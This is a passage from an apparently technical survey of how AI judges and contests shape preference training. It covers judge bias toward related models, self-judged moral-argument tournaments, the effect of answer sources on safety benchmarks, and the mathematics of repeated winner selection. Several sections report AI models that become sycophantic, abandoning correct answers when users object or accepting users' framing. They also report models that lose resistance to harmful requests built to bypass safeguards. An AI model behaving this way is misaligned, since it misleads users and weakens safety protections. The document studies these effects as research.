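where $A_i$ is the average of $W(i,i)$ and $W(i,j)$, and $A_j$ is the average of $W(j,j)$ and $W(j,i)$. If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge's student 40%, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%. Like the corrected measure of family preference, this one holds the student fixed and changes the judge.

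With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and judges, the score was 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. With GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero. Those two judges may still be biased, because the score would also be zero if both had the same bias.

Li and colleagues then varied the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair and the Mistral students:

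| Relation of the data's author to the judge | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3 |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3 |
| Same series of one family | 8.9 |
| Different series of one family | 2.8 |

In the inheritance tests, one Mistral model was trained on the judge's answers, and a second was trained on the first model's answers. The second model never saw the judge's answers, yet nearly all of the bias remained. A contestant that learned from the judge's answers could therefore pass on the judge's preferences, even if it and the judge have different names and developers. The low score for different series is harder to interpret because the judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro) were also older and weaker.

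Much of the bias seems to depend on style. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove stylistic features, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting features lowered it by almost as much. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students, so asking a judge whether an answer looks familiar won't expose the bias.

The training method also made a large difference. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a large model's answers gave the score of 23.6%, while DPO, where the large model only chose between two sampled answers, gave 5.2%. The DPO students had first trained on human-written data, so the method may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that winner-only distillation is riskier than DPO when models related to the judge write many of the winning answers. The bias rose with the teacher's share of the training answers,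 with no safe threshold, so mixing in other data helps only in proportion to how much it reduces that share.

### A model that judges its own tournament

In some systems, the same model is both judge and contestant. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, in a tournament of moral arguments with the model itself as the judge. They wanted to know whether a model that learns to argue well also learns to judge moral questions well.

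The model trained on 156 dilemmas from four classic novels. Each dilemma had two duties that a logic solver had confirmed couldn't both be met. For each one, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. It then judged all 28 pairs of arguments in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the verdict changed with the order. Each argument's score was its strength, estimated from these results with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties, minus a penalty for length. Training made the model more likely to produce an argument if it scored above the average of the other seven.

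Before training, the model was a passable judge. On 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated, it gave the same verdict in both orders for two thirds, and in 78.5% of those it chose the argument that people preferred. The researchers then compared the model before and after training on three outside benchmarks:

| What the benchmark measures | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes with the order of the options | 14.3 | 6.6 |
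| Advice is indirect or hedged | 25.5 | 6.2 |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Model accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Model picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 |

The model became more decisive and consistent, but no better at judging moral questions. It also accepted the user's premises more often, and an evaluation by a larger model not used in the training showed a change in the same direction. The self-judged reward favoured words like "must" and "should" more than any other language feature measured, and the model used them much more often after training. Nothing in the tournament rewarded the model for questioning a premise, and accepting the prompt's premise is probably the easiest way to reach a firm verdict.

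Training also made the model worse at judging, although its answers to dilemmas became steadier. On the human-rated arguments, its verdict changed with the order of the arguments in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training, so the reward based on its verdicts was less consistent.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used one size of model and trained it once in each setup. They did not test a fixed outside judge, so self-judging may not be the cause. Any judge that rewards good arguments might have the same effect. The results do show that a judge's consistency is weak evidence that its verdicts are good, including when developers choose a judge because it rarely reverses itself.

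### Remedies on the judge's side

The usual remedy for biased judges is a panel of different models. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) replaced GPT-4 with three smaller models from Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI. The panel's ranking of chatbots correlated at 0.92 with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4's ranking, and the panel cost about a seventh as much. When the panel graded answers on question-answering tests, its scores also differed less from human scores than any single judge's did.

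However, a panel has fewer independent opinions than members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on questions about how two sentences relate, each of which 100 people had answered. If $k$ judges make errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2 votes. The panel scored 72.0% on one dataset, about the same as its best member, and fell behind its best member on two others and on a test of pairwise preferences. (Developers would need an answer key to know which member is best.) Using only one judge from each family didn't help, and the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors all came from different families.

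Other studies find more value in mixing judges from different model families. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations that were worth only 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat each judge alone. Errors were less correlated across families (0.34) than within them (0.53). On three of the four biases in *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second judge from another family corrected more of the first judge's mistakes than a larger model from the same family did.

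These results are compatible, because a balanced panel can cancel biases that point in different directions, such as family preferences, but not errors that its members share. This works only while the panel stays balanced, and Sparta's reputation weights could upset the balance by giving frequent winners a bigger vote.

A tuned open judge is another option. *JudgeArena* searches over models, prompts and scoring formats for the settings that agree best with human votes at low cost. With these settings, the open model Gemma-4-31B agreed with people as well as Gemini 3.1 Flash did, at about half the price. An open judge also won't change without notice, and developers can compute the probability it assigns to each contestant's answers, which gives an early warning of family preference.

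But agreement with people was still low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.17 for both judges (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The task is noisy, and the toolkit's developers reached only 0.20 when they relabelled 200 battles by hand. Elo ratings from the tuned judge differed from human ones by 54 points on average, more than the 29-point advantage that Luo and colleagues reported for contest-selected data in Arena Learning. The search also didn't test for family preference. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that even a strong reward model, trained specifically for judging, was still susceptible to several biases.

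Developers can also correct verdicts afterwards. Li and colleagues took human-labelled comparisons in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs, and measured how much more often GPT-4 as a judge erred in that model's favour than against it. The difference was 17.8 percentage points. Changing the prompt did not reduce it (18.3 points), but calibration on a separate set of examples cut it to 7.3.

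The choice of comparison model also affects the ranking. To save money, benchmarks such as Arena-Hard compare every model with a single *anchor* instead of with each other. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 anchors with five judges, using about 870,000 judgments. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well each ranking matched the human one. Depending on the judge, tau was 0.18 to 0.31 higher with the best anchor than with the worst. When they compared all pairs of models without an anchor, tau was 0.18 higher with the best judge than with the worst, so the choice of anchor mattered at least as much as the choice of judge.

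Middling models made the best anchors. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, beat every other model, so those prompts didn't help rank the others. Arena Learning's target gained more from stronger rivals, so the best model to learn from may be a poor anchor. An anchor should be about as good as the models being tested, so the right choice also changes as the target improves. A well-chosen anchor makes better use of the judgments but doesn't correct them, so a judge's preference for related models still affects the ranking.

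## A controlled test of multi-model data on general and safety benchmarks

The choice of models that write the answers may matter even when the judge is fair. In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues trained the same models on the same prompts with direct preference optimization (DPO) and varied the source of the answers. The source had little effect on general benchmarks but a large effect on safety. Models gave the fewest harmful answers after training on pairs they had written themselves.

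### Seven sources of preference pairs

The six target models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and two come from each of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned each target on 100,000 examples, half of them about safety. They then ran DPO on preference pairs for 10,000 prompts, using seven sources:

- Own answers: the target writes several answers, and a reward model picks the best and the worst.
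- Six-model pool: all six targets answer, and a reward model picks the best and the worst.
- Eleven-model pool: the same, with GPT-4o and four larger open models added.
- Larger model: a larger open model's answer always wins against the target's own.
- GPT-4o: GPT-4o's answer always wins against the target's own.
- Dataset's preferred answer: the winning answer from an existing dataset always wins against the target's own.
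- Original pairs: the dataset's existing pairs, unchanged.

The pools are the closest to a contest because any model's answer can win or lose. When a larger model, GPT-4o or the dataset supplies the winner, the target model's answer is always treated as the loser, even if it was better.

### General benchmarks: almost no difference

Wang and colleagues tested general ability with ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and Winogrande, which cover knowledge and common sense. For each target model, the average scores from the seven data sources differ by at most two percentage points. Training on the target's own answers gives an average score at least as high as training on either pool for all six targets.

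This is weaker than the abstract's claim that multi-model data "enhances performance on general tasks". The paper gives no scores from before DPO, so it doesn't show that any of the datasets improved the targets. Its discussion of the results also calls the sources comparable.

Some differences between benchmarks also cancel out in the averages. With GPT-4o as the fixed winner, every target scored 4 to 11 points higher on TruthfulQA than with its own answers. None scored higher on MMLU, and one of the Mistral models scored six points lower.

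These are mostly multiple-choice tests, so they barely measure the quality of written answers, which is where Arena Learning's target came closest to its teachers. None is a dedicated mathematics test. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), which likewise varied only the source of the DPO data, found that a model's own answers help mainly on tasks with a right answer, such as mathematics, and that the source matters little on open-ended tasks.

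### Safety: the target's own answers did best

For the safety comparison, Wang and colleagues took the 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training. They tested each trained model on 100 harmful requests from a public set called AdvBench. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5, the most harmful grade, counted as a successful attack. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks, so lower is safer:

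| Source of the pairs | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14 |
| Eleven-model pool | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22 |
| Original pairs | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 26 |
| Six-model pool | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28 |
| GPT-4o always wins | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 54 |
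| Larger model always wins | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 55 |
| Dataset's preferred answer always wins | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 57 |

Fixed winners did far worse than the pools, and the gap is too large and consistent to be chance. The advantage of own answers over the pools is less certain. Own answers came first for every target, but for three targets they beat the better pool by only two or three points, and with 100 requests, a rate of 30% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Repeating the test with prompts from another safety dataset, HH-RLHF, gave the same overall pattern.

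The ranking also depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues report a second one, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal phrase. On this measure, training on the eleven-model pool was safer than training on the target model's own answers for five of the six targets, and level on the sixth. The average attack success rate was 36% with the pool and 54% with own answers.

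GPT-4o's grades are probably more accurate than the phrase count. After training on the six-model pool, the older Mistral model had an attack success rate of 89% by the phrase count and 3% by GPT-4o's grades, so it must have avoided serious harm without using the expected phrases. But GPT-4o is only one grader, and answers it graded 4 count as safe here. Its average grades also favour own answers for all six targets, though by less than a tenth of a point for three of them.

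Wang and colleagues didn't report attack success rates before DPO, so it's unclear whether the fixed winners made the targets less safe or just failed to make them safer. They also didn't check whether the safest models had started refusing harmless requests.

### Winning answers that are easy to spot

Wang and colleagues think the targets learned to recognise the winner's style. In the example about the salty sea, suppose A always wins and always opens with a heading, which T never does. T can then lower its DPO loss by learning to write headings, whether or not it learns to explain why the sea is salty. On harmful requests, it could learn GPT-4o's phrasing without learning when to refuse.

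The training curves fit this account. With GPT-4o as the fixed winner, the DPO loss dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps. When the winner was one of the target model's own answers, the loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high. The researchers also trained a very simple model, a linear classifier, to tell winning answers from losing ones. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the target's almost perfectly, but its scores for the best and worst of the target's own answers overlapped.

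Across the six targets and all the sources, the safest models came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate. Very easy pairs gave poor safety, and so did very hard ones, perhaps because the two answers in a very hard pair hardly differed in safety. The easiest pairs to separate were also those with fixed winners, so the pattern suggests, but doesn't show, that separability caused the harm.

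Attempts to remove the shortcut failed. In one set of pairs with the dataset's preferred answer as the fixed winner, the attack success rate was 51%. It was 49% after matching the average length of winners and losers, 60% after removing stray formatting, and 53% after matching the answers' relevance to the prompt. With only 100 requests, any of these changes could be noise. Either the shortcut is subtler than length, format or relevance, or the shortcut explanation is wrong.

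Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much a fixed pair of models gives away. If the fixed winner shows some feature of style with probability $p_w$ and the fixed loser with probability $p_l$, independently, then that feature alone identifies the winning answer with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_w - p_l|.$$

Suppose A uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and T in 20%. If A always wins, a model that picks the answer with bullet points, and guesses when both or neither have them, picks the winner 85% of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't change this. If a judge instead gives A 60% of the wins and T 40%, for reasons unrelated to bullet points, the accuracy falls to 57%. Splitting the wins protects less against this shortcut if the judge likes bullet points or if better models tend to use them.

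### Style or bad labels

Fixed winners also differ from the other sources in that nobody checks which answer is safer. If the target refuses a harmful request and the fixed winner partly complies, DPO trains the target away from its own refusal. A reward model would often choose the refusal instead. Wang and colleagues describe versions of the GPT-4o and larger-model pairings in which a reward model chooses the winner, but leave them out of their full table of safety results. The gap between fixed winners and own answers therefore reflects both where the answers came from and how they were labelled. The comparison between own answers and the pools is cleaner, since a reward model labels both.

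Bad labels are unlikely to be the whole problem. *InCo-DPO* (2025) also used a stronger model's answer as the winner and the target model's own answer as the loser, but dropped every pair in which the reward model preferred the target's answer. Training on the remaining pairs still gave worse results than training on the target's own answers alone.

### Later tests of pools and fixed pairs

Curci and colleagues ran the closest follow-up, but tested only general ability. They compared a dataset built with many models and a judge against datasets that each used a single pair of models to answer the same prompts again, with the larger model always counted as the winner. Across four benchmarks, the multi-model data raised a 1-billion-parameter target model's average score by 4.8 points, while the fixed pairs on average left it unchanged. For one fixed pair whose answers differed little in length,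 a classifier that saw only formatting scored 83% at telling winners from losers, where guessing scores 50%. It scored 100% for another pair, chosen as an extreme case.

They then drew answers from nine models and chose winners by the models' benchmark results instead of using a judge. The resulting data beat the average fixed pair for three of four targets, but stayed well below the judged data. The trouble therefore seems to come from fixed roles, and having many models in the pool reduces it. This reading fits Wang and colleagues' results, where both pools were much safer than any fixed winner, and is compatible with Sparta's gains from a varied pool.

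Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, got the opposite result on general ability. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), on fixed pairs of small models. The best pair matched the original Tülu 3 data, for which GPT-4o had judged answers from a pool that included much stronger models. Their safety tests are more useful here because they include the starting model. In this table, higher is better, and "resistance" means refusing harmful requests written to get around a model's safeguards:

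| Training data | General average | Refusal of harmful requests | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Judged pool | 63.0 | 95.6 | 79.1 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 61.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 | 96.3 | 74.7 |

All four datasets lowered resistance, and the judged pool lowered it more than two of the three fixed pairs did. Ordinary refusals barely changed, so a test made up mostly of plain harmful requests, such as AdvBench, could have missed the drop.

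Geng and colleagues suggest that the target picked up a real weakness from Qwen 3B, which resists such requests less well than Qwen 1.5B. But Llama 3B resists them better than Llama 1B, and training on that pair still lowered the target's score by eight points. Geng and colleagues also suspect that the prompts, which all four datasets shared, contributed to the drop. The judged pool included some of the target's own answers, but no dataset consisted only of those answers, so the experiment can't confirm or refute Wang and colleagues' main finding.

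*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that preference pairs transfer real differences in behaviour. It studies how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model, DPO raised this rate from 12% to 32%. In about half of the preference data, the answer from Qwen3-32B was always preferred to the one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Training on that half alone raised the rate to 35%, while swapping the winners and losers lowered it to 0.6%. The other half, which used judged answers from 23 models, produced a much smaller increase.

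The data contained almost no conversations in which a user corrected the model, and none in which the model wrongly gave in, so a developer who checked the examples one by one would have found nothing wrong. Yet across 15 pairs of teachers, the ratio between the winner's and loser's rates of giving in explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates.

On this account, using GPT-4o as the fixed winner should have made Wang and colleagues' target models safer, provided GPT-4o refuses more harmful requests than they do. It may have, but the researchers report no rate from before training to compare with. Still, those pairs were far less useful than the target's own answers, and a style shortcut or bad labels could explain why.

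Bilibili, a Chinese video company, made the same choice in safety training for a small chat model, according to *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). When human-written refusals were the winning answers, the model refused too often and lost other abilities. The developers switched to refusals that the model wrote itself under a special instruction, which they say avoided both problems, though they give no figures.

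### Keeping several models without the style shortcut

These results count against contests in which one strong model nearly always wins, but they don't rule out preference pairs from contests in general. Arena Learning moved somewhat toward such a lopsided contest, as OpenChat came to write most of the losing answers. Developers can check for the problem with little compute by training a classifier on formatting alone and seeing how well it predicts the winner.

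In *FuseChat-3.0*, Yang, Wan and colleagues (2025) tried a more direct remedy. They collected several answers per prompt from each of four large models, but built each preference pair from the best and worst answers of a single model. Style then reveals much less about which answer won, while the target still learns from several teachers. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the target, DPO on these pairs raised the average over 14 benchmarks from 43.2 to 47.3. Yang and colleagues didn't compare this with pairs from different models on the same prompts, so it is unclear how much the pairing itself helped. They also ran no safety tests. An earlier method, *Weighted-Reward Preference Optimization for Implicit Model Fusion* (2024), keeps answers from both the target and other models as winners and weights them to reduce the mismatch.

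For safety prompts, the target model's own answers, labeled by a reward model or safety filter, are the better default. This only works if the target sometimes writes a safe answer.

### Does the warning apply to imitation?

Wang and colleagues tested only DPO, so their results don't show whether winner-only distillation has the same weakness. That method uses no losing answers, so the target model can't learn a contrast between two styles, but it still copies the winner's style.

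Geng and colleagues showed the difference with a simple experiment on bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 per answer. After imitating answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which three headings beat two, it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. Imitation pulled the model towards the examples, while DPO carried it far beyond them. (Imitation can overshoot too: examples with nine headings led to 24.6.)

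Similarly, Blank and colleagues found that training models to imitate the winning answers increased giving in less than half as much as DPO did. The preference leakage experiments had the opposite result, but in those the teacher wrote the answers only for SFT, so who wrote the answers may matter more than the training method.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that training the model to imitate Qwen3-32B's answers made it worse at that stage, but training it to prefer the same answers over Qwen3-0.6B's made it better. Yang and colleagues' first training stage is close to winner-only distillation, because the target model imitates the highest-scoring answer from any of the large models. This stage raised the average benchmark score for four of the five targets, by 0.4 to 2.7 points, and lowered it by 1.1 points for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the strongest target.

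The best evidence on imitation and safety comes from Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*. They told a model that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, kept the answers that a safety filter accepted, and trained the model to reproduce them without the instruction. Their safety score averages the rates of harmful answers on three tests with the rate of refusing harmless requests, so lower is better. This method beat all the alternatives, including methods that imitate a larger teacher, on six of seven target models. For Qwen3-8B, the score fell from 19.6 to 4.5.

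The gain depended on the instruction. When Lee and colleagues left it out and only filtered the model's ordinary answers, Qwen3-8B scored 21.3, slightly worse than before training. Their filter belongs to the same Llama Guard family as the grader on the three harm tests, so some of the gain may reflect which answers that filter accepts.

A smaller experiment by Lee and colleagues gives a reason not to extend Wang and colleagues' conclusion to imitation. They had two models of similar size, from different families, generate safety answers in the same way, then trained each model on the other's answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B gained 14.3 points on safety from Qwen3-1.7B's answers, compared with 8.0 from its own. But reasoning got worse in both models, and Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning average fell by 22.6 points.

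## What happens when only winners are kept, round after round

Wang and colleagues trained their models once on each dataset. Arena Learning and Sparta repeat the contest, so the winners of one round shape the answers that compete in the next, and a slight bias in the judge's verdicts can build up. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out the long-run effect of this kind of repetition in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They had in mind image generators such as Midjourney, which shows users four images per request. The images users choose to enlarge go into a public dataset that later models can train on. The same mathematics describes a language model that imitates winning answers.

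### The update rule

In each round the model writes $K$ answers to a prompt and the judge keeps one. If answer $a_i$ has reward $r(a_i)$, the judge keeps it with probability

$$P(\text{judge keeps } a_i) = \frac{\exp r(a_i)}{\exp r(a_1) + \dots + \exp r(a_K)}.$$

With two answers, this is again the Bradley-Terry curve, applied to single answers. The model then trains to imitate the kept answers and writes the next round's candidates. Because training uses neither the rewards nor the losing answers, this is pure winner-only distillation.

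If the model learns to reproduce the kept answers in exactly the right proportions, its probability of giving answer $x$ changes from $p_t(x)$ to

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,H_t(x), \qquad H_t(x) = K \times \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{judge keeps } x)\big],$$

where the average is over the $K-1$ competing answers, which come from the same model. The factor $H_t(x)$ is above 1 for answers that usually win and below 1 for those that usually lose. It can't exceed $K$, because an answer can at best win every time it comes up.

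### Two styles of equal quality

Suppose the model explains why the sea is salty in two styles, bullet points and plain paragraphs, and the two are equally good. When they meet, the judge picks the bulleted answer 55% of the time, about the support that contestants in Awuni and colleagues' experiment got from judges of their own family. Let $p$ be the share of bulleted answers, and let the judge compare two answers at a time. Both are bulleted in $p^2$ of the battles, and one of each meets in $2p(1-p)$ of them, so the new share is

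$$p^2 + 0.55 \times 2p(1-p) = p + 0.1\,p(1-p).$$

Starting from 50%, the share rises to 52.5% after one round and 69% after eight. It passes 90% in round 22 and 99% in round 45. A sample of a hundred battles is too small to reliably tell this judge from a fair one.

The model's quality does not improve in the process. If the judge had no preference at all, the share would stay at 50%, apart from sampling noise. Keeping only winners therefore removes variety only when rewards differ consistently, but even a small consistent difference eventually removes it.

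### Why the reward rises, and where it stops

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average reward grows at least in proportion to its variance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_t[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\text{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward the starting model can reach. The result concerns $e^r$ and not $r$ itself, so the best answers count for more. A model whose answers all score about the same has little to gain from another round, while one with very uneven answers improves quickly. In the two-style example, the share of bulleted answers rises by 2.5 points in the first round but by less than a point once it has reached 90%. Biologists know a similar rule from natural selection, where average fitness rises with the variance in fitness.

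Each round also uses up some of the variance. In the limit it falls to zero, and the model's output converges to

$$p_*(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x) = r_*]}{P_0(r = r_*)}.$$

Keeping only winners, round after round, leaves the starting model with every answer below the top reward removed. The remaining answers keep their original proportions to one another, and selection alone can't add an answer that the starting model had no chance of writing.

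That limit is loose in theory, because a language model assigns almost any text some tiny probability. But an answer with a one-in-a-billion chance will almost never appear among 30,000 samples, and the judge can pick nothing better than the best answer that does appear.

Repeated selection also has an exact link to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the model maximises a learned reward minus the KL penalty, as in PPO. The optimal model's probabilities are proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. When the judge compares a very large number of answers, each round of selection multiplies the model's probabilities by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales them. After $t$ rounds they are proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$, which is the RLHF solution with $\beta = 1/t$.

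Ten rounds of keeping winners amount to one run of RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$, and a hundred rounds to one with $\beta = 0.01$. Developers choose how far the model may drift in RLHF, but repeated selection weakens the penalty on drift every round without anyone deciding that it should. In theory, the penalty also weakens if developers run reinforcement learning or direct preference optimization (DPO) several times with the same rewards and reset the reference copy to the latest model each time. Three rounds at $\beta = 0.3$ then have the same solution as a single round at $\beta = 0.1$.

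### Bias amplification in image models

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. They started with an image generator trained on 50,000 of these photographs. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, a simulated judge kept 2,500, and the generator trained on those. A separate image classifier with about 92% accuracy supplied the rewards.

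In one experiment, the reward was the classifier's estimate of the probability that an image showed an airplane. Over ten rounds, the generator collapsed to producing airplanes, as the theorem predicts.

A second experiment is closer to a real contest, where nobody tells the judge to prefer a particular kind of answer. The reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it predicted. But the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the generator produced more and more of those classes. Three separate runs gave similar results.

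Precision, roughly the share of generated images that look realistic, rose in all the experiments. But without real photographs in the mix, the output as a whole became much less like the real collection, a problem that a developer looking at the images one at a time would have missed. Ferbach and colleagues attribute this change mostly to the unequal classes.

### Mixing in reference data

The standard remedy is to add *reference data* to every round, either human-made or from the original model. If reference data make up a share $\alpha$ of the training set, the update becomes

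$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\alpha)\,H_t(x)\,p_t(x) + \alpha\,p_{\text{ref}}(x).$$

Suppose half of each round's data are reference answers, split evenly between bullets and paragraphs. The share of bulleted answers then settles where

$$p = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5\,\big[\,p + 0.1\,p(1-p)\,\big],$$

which is at about 52.5%. With only 10% reference data it settles near 69%, and with 1% near 95%. Even a little reference data prevents complete collapse, because it brings back the losing style every round.

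In a third CIFAR-10 experiment, Ferbach and colleagues used real photographs for two thirds of the data in each round. The classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. They also proved that if the model starts from the same distribution as the reference data, its average reward always stays above that of the reference data.

But reference data also limit good changes. Suppose half of the model's answers are correct and the judge prefers a correct answer to a wrong one 80% of the time. Selection alone would raise the share of correct answers above 90% in four rounds. If half the training data in each round are reference answers, and only half of those are correct, the share levels off at about 64%. The reference data should therefore be varied in style but at least as accurate as the answers the developers hope to get.

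Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extended the theory to judges who are inconsistent or disagree with each other. They showed that the process always settles into a single end state, whatever the starting model, if

$$\alpha > 1 - \frac{1}{K}.$$

That means more than half reference data when the judge compares two answers at a time, and more than three quarters when it compares four. These shares are sufficient but not always necessary. The two-style example settles with far less reference data because the judge's preference is so weak. The general behavior below the threshold is an open question.

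The more useful result for choosing a judge concerns small errors. Without reference data, Zhao and colleagues proved that an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can lead to a completely different end state. In the example, a judge that prefers bullets 50.1% of the time eventually produces a model that writes only bullets, and one at 49.9% produces a model that never does. With two thirds reference data and two answers per comparison, changing every reward by up to 0.1 can shift at most 5% of the model's output, however many rounds follow. (The judge's 55% preference for bullets corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2.)

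### When some verdicts are hostile

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers what happens when some of the people choosing the winners are trying to spoil the model. The average reward is guaranteed to keep rising if the hostile users' rewards are positively correlated with those of genuine users, but not if the correlation is negative.

The model doesn't necessarily get worse in that case, because the outcome also depends on how many verdicts are hostile. If a fifth of the verdicts in the two-style example came from a judge with the opposite taste, the overall preference for bullets would fall from 55% to 53%, and the bulleted share would still rise, but more slowly. The trend would reverse only if hostile verdicts outnumbered the others.

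Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defence. It does still limit the damage. Ferbach and colleagues prove a cap on how common any answer can become. Their proof uses only the fact that picking one answer out of $K$ can't make any answer more than $K$ times as common, so the cap holds even if the judge is hostile. If the judge picks from pairs of answers and two thirds of the training data is reference data, no answer can ever become more than twice as probable as it is in the reference data.

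### When the judge's taste follows the model

So far the judge's preferences have stayed fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, October 2026) lets them drift towards whatever the model currently produces, as people's tastes may do when they read a lot of AI-written text. A language model's preferences could drift in the same way if it both judges the contest and trains on the results.

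Suppose the judge prefers bullets to paragraphs with a probability of 45% plus a tenth of bullets' current share. At a share of 50%, it is indifferent. If bullets start at 60%, the judge prefers them 51% of the time, so their share grows, which strengthens the preference further. They pass 90% after almost forty rounds. If bullets start at 40%, paragraphs win instead. The early lead decides the outcome, although neither style is better. If half the training data is reference data split evenly between the two styles, the share returns to 50% from either starting point.

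Wei and colleagues call the takeover "winner lock-in" and prove that any answer can become the only one left if it starts with a big enough advantage. But with features like those in their CIFAR-10 tests, the proof requires that the answer already make up more than 87.5% of the output and that the users' preference be close to it.

The experiments start from a more even position. When the simulated users started out preferring airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and when they started out preferring cats, cats took over. But the users' preferences moved only 1% per round towards the model's output, so the starting preference still made up about four fifths of the final one. A judge with a fixed preference would probably have given much the same result. The experiments therefore show how quickly a strong preference takes over, but provide little evidence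 on whether the drift in preferences makes the effect worse.

The theory also guarantees a single end state with enough reference data, but at the preference strength used in the experiments, the formula allows only about one model-written example in ten billion. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are worst-case, and much less reference data was enough in practice. With 90% reference data, the classes stayed nearly equal whichever one the users preferred at first.

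The choice of reference data mattered as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes to keep at least 8% of the output. When half the data was reference data, spread evenly over all ten classes, the four ended at 5.9% to 7.7%. When they chose the reference data to protect those four, a third was enough, and the four ended at 8.4% to 11.3%. A developer who knows which kinds of answer the judge tends to eliminate could protect them in the same way, by choosing reference examples of those kinds.

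### How well the theory fits real contests

In the theory, a single model competes against itself, but the rivals in a contest can be separate models, and the outcome depends heavily on whether they also train on the winners. If every contestant does, they all change together and the two-style formula applies to the whole pool. Sparta is close to this case, which is consistent with the fall in variety that Jiang and colleagues measured over eight rounds.

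Fixed rivals, as in Arena Learning, work like reference data. For example, if a target model trains on the winners of contests with one rival that always writes half its answers in bullets, the target's share of bulleted answers levels off at 55%. If it trains only on the rival's answers that beat its own, the share levels off at about 52.5%.

Here is how the share changes under different conditions, always starting from 50% and with the same judge:

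| What the model trains on | After 3 rounds (%) | After 8 rounds (%) | After 22 rounds (%) | In the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New winners only, two answers compared | 57.5 | 69.2 | 90.5 | 100 |
| New winners only, very many answers compared | 64.6 | 83.3 | 98.8 | 100 |
| Winners from all rounds plus the original data | 52.7 | 54.6 | 56.8 | 100 |
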